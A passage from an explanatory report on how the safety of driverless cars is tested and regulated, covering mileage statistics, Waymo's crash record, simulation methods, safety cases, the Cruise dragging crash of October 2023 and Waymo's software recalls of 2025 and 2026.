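Even a car that is safer than human drivers would often fail this test. One that is twice as safe has about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that is ten times as safe has about a 74% chance. After one death, the tester would need about 435 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion, and after two, about 578 million.

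Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for two harder questions and for two more common outcomes:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures during the test) | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
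| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The mileage in the second row depends on how much a count of deaths varies by chance. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96 times the square root of x, so it takes about 96 deaths to bring the margin down to 20% of the count. At the death rate for human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. The mileage in the third row allows for a one in five chance that the test misses the improvement. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would take 215 billion miles.

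### Why a software update reopens the question

The 275 million miles are evidence about the software that drove them. An update produces a different program, and as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, software that handles one input correctly may still fail on a similar one. Most updates probably leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged, so the old miles are still some evidence about the new version. The strength of that evidence depends on what the engineers changed, which can't be determined from the mileage.

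If the mileage count restarted with each software version, even a large fleet would drive too few miles to show that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported driving over 4 million miles a week. If a fleet of that size received new software every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. A month without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, or 16 times the human rate.

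### What Waymo's record can support

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. The total had been just over 220 million three months earlier, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, Waymo would have passed the RAND figure in early July and reached roughly 360 million miles by early December.

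Kalra and Paddock had said that a company could not drive such distances to prove its cars safe before releasing them. Waymo's mileage does not refute this, because Waymo drove most of those miles while running a public taxi service.

The company compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. The counts in the first three rows below were calculated from its published percentages and differences.

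| Crashes through June 2026 | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even the smallest count, three serious crashes, is compatible with a long-run average of at most about nine, still around 85% below the human figure. Injury crashes are also common enough to check a single software version. In one month's 17 million miles, human drivers would have about 65 and Waymo about 12, so a version that was much worse at ordinary driving would soon be noticeable. The published comparison instead pools every version since the start, because smaller groups would give less certain results.

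Deaths are still too rare for a useful comparison. Waymo does not compare them separately because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so a record of that length could just about show that Waymo was no worse, but only if there were no deaths. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the national one, it would have about an 87% chance of showing that it was no worse after 578 million miles, which it would reach around the end of 2027 at its present pace. The national rate is only a rough comparison, though, because it includes motorways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using it for city driving.

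Independent researchers have broadly confirmed these results on fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes than human drivers had and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers.

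Such comparisons depend heavily on judgement. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers kept only the company-reported crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was switched on, and only 64 of them involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's own analysis instead raises the injury figures for human drivers to allow for unreported crashes. It does not adjust for the time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

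The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims covering 25 million miles, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore account for little of the gap. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

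Even the independent study had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Other robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so the IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them.

### Situations that the fleet has not met

A low crash rate shows that a car handles common situations well. Waymo argues that at its scale these include many difficult ones, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light. This is a good argument for familiar dangers, but it gives little evidence about situations that each occur once in hundreds of millions of miles.

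Suppose a car meets something strange every 100,000 miles. If there are 1,000 kinds of strange situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives 271 million miles would probably meet all but about 70 kinds. If there are 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles, the fleet would have the same number of strange encounters, about 2,700, but would miss about 7,600 kinds. Roughly three quarters of its next strange encounters would then be of kinds it had not met before. An engineer can estimate that share from the number of kinds seen exactly once, using a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed for codebreaking. But someone must first decide what counts as a kind. For example, a fire hose across a lane on a rainy night may or may not be the same situation as one on a dry afternoon.

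Conditions can also cause a failure in combination, as they did in the bank's payment function. A car may handle a fire hose, a police officer's hand signals and a broken traffic light separately but fail when all three occur at one junction. Nobody can test every combination because there is no complete list of the conditions.

Mileage is also evidence only about the **operating domain**, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which the system may drive. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five areas that get no appreciable snow. A billion miles in Phoenix would not show how the car behaves on ice. The company picks the domain, so it can keep its crash rate low by avoiding difficult conditions. That is a sensible way to introduce the cars, but the crash rate may not hold in a new city.

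Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. Waymo had to recall its software, partly because of how its cars behaved around school buses, while its injury rate was far below that of human drivers.

### Simulation and scenario tests

In a simulator, the car's software drives through a virtual street. Engineers can replay a recording of a real drive with new software in control, which is a good way to check that an update has not brought back an old mistake. But the other road users are recorded, so they cannot react to what the new software does. If it brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind may drive straight through the simulated car.

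A **scenario test** describes a situation with a set of numbers. When another car cuts in, these might include its speed, the gap it leaves, its angle as it crosses and the grip of the road. A computer then varies these numbers. Ten values for each of six numbers make a million versions, which is too many to run on a test track but manageable in a data centre.

Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, then replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but crashes that people caused will not contain mistakes that only a machine would make.

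Varying the numbers evenly also does not give a crash rate, because some versions are far more common in real traffic than others. Simulating realistic traffic would give one, but dangerous moments would be as rare in the simulator as on the road. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng and colleagues addressed this by training the simulated drivers around the test car to make dangerous manoeuvres much more often than real drivers do, then correcting the result for the difference.

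The correction is a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Suppose, with invented figures, that another driver cuts in dangerously in one of 10,000 encounters, and that the test car crashes in 2% of these cases. The true rate is two crashes per million encounters, so a realistic simulation would produce one crash in 500,000. If the simulated drivers cut in dangerously in one of ten encounters, 10,000 encounters produce about 20 crashes. Each of these is 1,000 times as likely as in real traffic, so it counts as only a thousandth of a crash. The total is 0.02 crashes in 10,000 encounters, which is again two per million. In general, the estimate from N runs is

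(1/N) × Σ cᵢ · pᵢ/qᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if run i ended in a crash and 0 if it did not, pᵢ is the probability of the other drivers' behaviour in real traffic, and qᵢ is its probability in the simulator. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, if the simulated drivers can still do everything that might cause a crash in real traffic.

Choosing which manoeuvre to make more common, and when, is difficult. Nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, so an AI model trained on all of them gets almost no useful information. Feng's group removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while feeding it simulated traffic. They report that their method measured the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

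The faster method is "unbiased" in the sense that its result matches what a very long simulation with the realistic traffic model would have given, so any errors in that model remain. If real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate in the example is ten times too low. Feng's group based its traffic on recordings of real driving, which give a good measure of how often people change lanes but contain few rare objects such as fire hoses.

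### Worlds that an AI model generates

One recent method generates the scene itself. In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces camera images and lidar readings, which measure distances with laser light. An engineer can change the weather or add an object with a written instruction, rearrange the road and the other traffic, or simulate what would have happened if the car had driven differently. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

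One objection is that a simulator contains only what its makers or its data put into it. If nobody thought of a fire hose and no recording shows one, the car will drive a billion simulated miles without encountering one. Waymo replies that Genie 3 learned from a very wide range of videos, so it can produce things that Waymo's own cars have never recorded. A simulator can also combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, which would help test the three conditions at one junction.

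This answers only part of the objection. Someone still has to request the elephant, or write a program that generates strange requests at random. The generated scene may also look right but be physically wrong, for example in how laser light reflects from floodwater, so a car that passes the simulated test may fail on a real flooded street. Engineers can check generated scenes against recordings of ordinary events, but they have few or no recordings of the rare events they most need to simulate. Importance sampling also cannot turn the results into a crash rate, because nobody knows how often an elephant blocks a road. Generated worlds are therefore more useful for finding faults than for showing that few remain.

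A regulatory proposal from June 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limits of each of their simulation tools.

### The safety case

Since neither mileage nor simulation is sufficient, regulators increasingly ask for a **safety case**, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It consists of claims, arguments that support them, and evidence for the arguments. For the fire hose, part of it might read:

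- **Claim:** The car does not drive over fire hoses.
- **Argument:** It recognises a hose on the road. If it fails to, it recognises the fire engine and keeps its distance.
- **Evidence:** Track tests with real hoses, simulated scenes in different light and weather, and recordings of fire engines that the fleet has met.

A reviewer can challenge each step, which is an advantage over a pass mark. For example, they might ask what happens if the fire engine is round the corner, and the company would then have to find more evidence or restrict where the car drives.

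Two standards shape how companies do this. UL 4600, which the US standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, contains long lists of things the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment. Once the cars are in use, the company must also track measurements that would reveal a false claim in the safety case. The standard sets no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

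ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers dangers that arise even though nothing is broken, for instance because a sensor cannot see well enough. Its term for a circumstance that exposes such a weakness is "triggering condition", which is close in meaning to the trigger of a rare fault. The standard divides situations into four groups, according to whether they are dangerous and whether the developers know about them. Developers should make the known dangers acceptable and search for unknown ones until few are likely to remain, though the standard cannot give a number for "few".

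Measuring close calls could help, because they are much more common than crashes. The European Commission tested two such measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. People drove the cars in those recordings, so it is unclear whether the measure works equally well for automated cars.

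A safety case, like the written requirement in a formal proof, may leave something out, and the company that writes it also wants to sell the car. Road data provide a partial check, and Waymo describes its crash statistics as a post-release test of its safety case. These statistics can show that a claim about common crashes was wrong, but they take a long time to reveal a mistake about rare ones.

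### The UN rules in late 2026

In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict pass-or-fail tests. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their test methods, including simulators, are credible and that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also report how the cars perform after release and fit each car with a device that records safety data.

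The system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but this requirement has no numerical threshold. In May the United Kingdom proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could compare the system with a model of a good driver or set out how a good driver behaves, so two manufacturers could meet the same requirement by different standards.

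Neither text was automatically binding by early December 2026. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot come into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. The second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement and takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law.

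The United States has joined only the 1998 agreement. NHTSA, its road safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving systems, which may include a chapter on safety cases. It is accepting comments until July 2027.

The working groups have already found gaps in the new rules. In papers from the autumn listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them. Japan warns that if a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to deciding where to steer, investigators may be unable to reproduce the car's behaviour after an accident or trace its cause, even with the recorded data.

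## The Cruise crash of October 2023, reconstructed from the car's records

Japan's warning concerns cars in which one AI model does everything. The robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, used separate components to detect objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path, and recorded each component's output. After one of these cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street on 2 October 2023, engineers could reconstruct its behaviour to a hundredth of a second.

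Most public information about the crash comes from an investigation that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities regulator, together with a technical annex by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines from both documents and judged the car's design more harshly than either firm did.

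### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi was waiting at a red light with nobody on board. A Nissan with a human driver was in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. A woman began to cross the street on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The times in the table are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

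| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | 13.5 |
| −4.7 | She stops there because oncoming traffic blocks her way | 15 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact | 18.4 |
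| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over with her underneath | up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

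The woman survived with severe injuries. The Nissan's driver fled.

### Could the robotaxi have avoided hitting her?

The robotaxi detected the woman 38 seconds before it hit her and tracked her without difficulty until the Nissan struck her. It sped up by about 8 mph while she was crossing its lane, because a machine-learning component correctly predicted that she would be out of the way in time. But Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and a slower car would have had more time to react when the Nissan hit her.

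About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were already consistent with a collision. The planning component checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they would hit each other. As the woman tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof, the software recognised her only intermittently, and it finally braked because something it could not identify was in the road ahead.

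Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. A computer can react faster. Exponent calculates that the robotaxi would have stopped in time if its software had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as the woman landed in its lane, but the software requested it about half a second later.

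Exponent nevertheless writes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, which happened two seconds before that deadline. The two statements seem to conflict, and Cruise blacked out much of the analysis around them. Koopman complains that the annex keeps changing its standard of comparison. In his view, it credits the car with superhuman foresight when the car speeds up towards a pedestrian, then excuses the late braking because a person could not have braked in time either.

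### Why the car moved again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose between several responses. One was an emergency stop, after which the car stayed where it was. Another was to pull over out of traffic. The choice depended on what the car had hit, which side of the car had taken the impact and how serious the collision seemed. Exponent reconstructed the decision as follows:

1. The collision detection system registered an impact.
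2. To find out where on the car it had occurred, the system looked up where the tracked objects had been just beforehand. The woman was so close that the lidar could see only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. A side impact counted as less serious than a frontal one, so the software chose to pull over.
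4. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop. But its digital map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position and drove on.

It apparently took two errors to move the car, just as it took two exceptions to release a payment from the invented bank. The car would have made an emergency stop if the system had recorded a frontal impact. Even with the impact location wrong, it might have stayed put if the map had been right. Exponent calls the wrong impact location the root cause and the map a contributing factor. It found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed, so the crash falls under ISO 21448.

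Pulling over makes sense after most collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another crash or block an ambulance. San Francisco had complained repeatedly about stranded Cruise cars. In this crash, however, a person was under the car, which made moving far more dangerous than staying put. The industry calls the result of pulling over a "minimal risk condition", but Koopman notes that the term refers only to a stable stop and does not guarantee that the risk is minimal.

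The car had other evidence that something was wrong. Its left camera showed the woman's lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them. A front wheel spun because her body was holding the car back. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

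*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists, among the precautions that could have prevented the dragging, a rule that a car which may have hit a person does not move until a human has looked. The designers could have adopted this rule without foreseeing that a woman would be thrown off a Nissan, a sequence that some Cruise employees called an "insane hypothetical" and thought nobody could have been expected to plan for. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving by then. The drawback of such a rule is that cars would block traffic for longer after minor bumps.

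Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, at first kept the rest of the fleet on the road, calling the crash an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. The record therefore included only one case of how the software behaved after injuring a pedestrian, and the software failed badly in that case.

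### Replaying the log

The robotaxi's log contained camera and lidar recordings, the objects the software had tracked, the paths it had predicted for them, and data on braking, steering and wheel speeds. Exponent's engineers went through it frame by frame in Webviz, a viewing program that Cruise had developed. This shows what the software did. To find out what it would have done under other conditions, engineers use **log replay**, which means feeding the recorded sensor data into the software again. For this crash, a replay could go like this:

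1. Run the original software with the original map and check that it reports a side impact again. If it does not, the replay lacks something that mattered, such as the exact moment at which each piece of data arrived.
2. Correct the label in the map and change nothing else. If the software now keeps the car where it is, the map error was necessary for the dragging.
3. Put the old map back, install a new version of the collision software, and see whether it orders an emergency stop.

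The second and third steps are **counterfactual**, meaning that they test what would have happened if one thing had been different. Replay suits them because the change has no effect until the car has stopped, so the recording up to that moment is as valid for the new version as for the old one.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled its software by reporting a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that a car with the updated collision software would have remained stationary on 2 October. The recall covered 950 cars and software dating back two years. Cruise had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar collisions to find out when the fault could recur. The filing describes the circumstances as rare but does not give the number of simulations or their results, and its account of the defect leaves out the map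 error.

Even if the claim is right, it concerns a single crash. A car that always stays put after a collision could be left on a railway crossing. To find such side effects, engineers would have to replay many past collisions and examine every one in which the old and new versions behave differently.

Replay helps much less with the first impact. Suppose a new version slows down as soon as the woman steps into the crosswalk. The robotaxi is then further back than it was in reality, so a simulator has to generate what its cameras would have seen from there. The recorded Nissan also cannot react to the change, although drivers often slow down when the car beside them slows for a pedestrian. Engineers can replace it with a model of a human driver, but then the result depends on the model.

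Learned components also limit the analysis. Engineers could read the rule that a side impact calls for pulling over. But Cruise's prediction component was a deep-learning model, so the log shows which paths it predicted but not why. The same is probably true of the component that kept losing track of the woman. Engineers can edit the recording, for example by removing headlight glare, and check whether the software then recognises her. That may show what made the difference in this recording, but it doesn't explain how the software would respond to another person in an unusual position.

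### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved forward with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials later that day. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and let the video "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The city's transport, police and fire departments saw the dragging on video and discussed it with the company. Journalists got a video that ended before the dragging began. Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news reports that blamed their car for the accident and left out the Nissan.

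Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, due within a day, also did not mention the dragging, although Koopman notes that the company's deputy general counsel and communications director had both approved a draft. A second report, filed on 11 October, omitted it as well. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise first included the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on 2 November.

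Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not show that Cruise meant to mislead them. The firm had not interviewed any regulators, and it could not determine from computer records which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Earlier that year it had agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities regulator.

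Vogt had resigned by then. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the company also dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise never reopened its driverless service.

### Evidence that only the operator holds

Outsiders could have discovered the dragging without Cruise's data. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood and found pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi stopped. But the false side impact and the map error left no trace on the street, so anyone investigating why the car moved has to rely on Cruise's records.

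Exponent inspected the car but depended on Cruise for the log, the design documents and explanations of the software. It also reviewed Cruise's own earlier analysis of the cause. Exponent says it cannot guarantee that this material was accurate or complete. Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, says Exponent is known for working with defendants. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

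The main finding is still credible, because it is unflattering to Cruise and the company recalled its software on the same grounds. The evidence is weaker than in the Volkswagen case, though. Felix Domke could extract the engine software from his own car and test his explanation by driving it, but Cruise never sold its cars, so no independent researcher could do the same.

### What companies must report now

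NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has set the federal reporting rules since June 2025. It applies to the companies that NHTSA names in it, and covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was active at any time from 30 seconds beforehand. For automated driving systems, the duties are:

| Crash | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opens, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
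| Other crashes with damage likely to exceed $1,000, or with less damage if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | The 15th of the following month |
| Important new information about a crash already reported | The 15th of the month after the company receives it |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. This order would have given Cruise five days to file its first report, which would have been enough time because Cruise knew about the dragging within seven hours.

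In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged for now and announced plans to make it a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. The reports are meant to help NHTSA choose which crashes to investigate, so they contain only basic information, far less than a replay would need. NHTSA also says that companies sometimes reported the wrong type of automation under earlier versions of the order. The agency's planned voluntary guidance will cover remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

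Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold from the public the software version, whether the car was within its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this could hide critical details. The Cruise crash supports the objection. The standard fields would record that a car had hit and seriously injured a pedestrian, but the fact that it then drove on with her underneath would probably appear only in the written description.

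## Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026: school buses, floods, closed lanes and police signals

In a **software recall** like Cruise's, no car has to go back to a workshop, but the company must still describe to NHTSA the defect, the events that led to the recall and the planned fix. NHTSA publishes these filings, which usually explain a failure better than the standard fields of a crash report. The table lists six filings that Waymo made in 2025 and 2026.

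| Filed | Situation | Cars | Incidents reported | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Gates and chains across the road | 1,212 | 16 collisions | New software |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | 3,067 | 12 traffic citations | New software |
| May 2026 | Flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | A pause in freeway driving, then new software |
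| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | A pause in freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Police hand signals | 4,488 | 1 collision | New software |

The first four rows come from the filings. The November figures come from press accounts of the filings, chiefly Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo wrote all the filings, so they reflect its own view of what went wrong. NHTSA's form has a space for the cause of the defect. Waymo gave no cause there in any of the first four filings, though it partly explained the cause elsewhere in some of them.

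The date of a recall doesn't always show when the cars were updated. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), on the gates and chains, Waymo states that it had updated every car by 26 December 2024. It filed the recall more than four months later, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations".

### Cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Waymo's cars usually slowed down or stopped, but some then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

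NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to the combination of an old rule and a new prediction method. The software already had a rule against blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that used a different method to predict what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, and the old rule then made the car move off. Waymo says the rule had never had this effect before the update, so earlier tests of it could not have revealed the problem.

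The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that makes its cars prioritise waiting for a school bus over getting out of its way. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

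This explanation does not seem to cover every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases since May, three months before Waymo released the new version. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Austin's school district had counted 20 by 1 December. The two cities had 26 cases in total, but Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault it described. Some of the other cases presumably had a different cause, which the correction may not have fixed.

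Austin's school district said the 20th citation came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets at the times children get on and off buses, and a spokesperson said Waymo refused. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said he believed the updates had made the cars better than human drivers in this respect.

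In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. Most of the incidents it had on record happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because school buses hardly run during the summer holidays and a citation requires somebody to see or film the car. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

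The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, is separately investigating how the cars behave around school buses, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Both agencies are also investigating why a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Nobody has publicly linked that collision to the school bus fault.

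### Water that the car detected and entered

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo describes the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), saying that its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, and the surface of the water doesn't show how deep it is.

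The filing mentions only this event. Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water on 4 April.

On the day of the second event, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules so that its cars would avoid fast roads when flooding was likely. It called this an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. The interim remedy apparently did not keep the cars out of water. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In its reply to the recall filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since finished the final remedy.

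### Construction zones, a repair and a ban

Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 incidents on three days the following spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

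One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS San Francisco about such a ride in May. As the lanes merged, his car sped up through the construction zone and police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Waymo says the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. For example, a car might steer between two cones to avoid a merging lorry because the software rated the lorry as the greater danger. Waymo does not state how many incidents each cause explains.

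On 19 May Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on 16 June, started to return to freeways on 25 June and finished the update by 29 June. The new version recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight against other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside such a zone. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote staff could help more if a car still entered a zone.

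The failures returned in the autumn. Rivers reports that, according to the November recall documents, Waymo's cars had eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The eight probably include one that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates to 5 November, when three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, gives that date and reports a different failure the next day, when a Waymo tried to get past police carrying out a traffic break.

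In a traffic break, police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic, so that someone can clear debris or deal with an accident further on. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it in California. He slowed down anyway, because a police car swerving in front of him with its lights on clearly meant that he shouldn't pass. The Waymo in a traffic break briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way.

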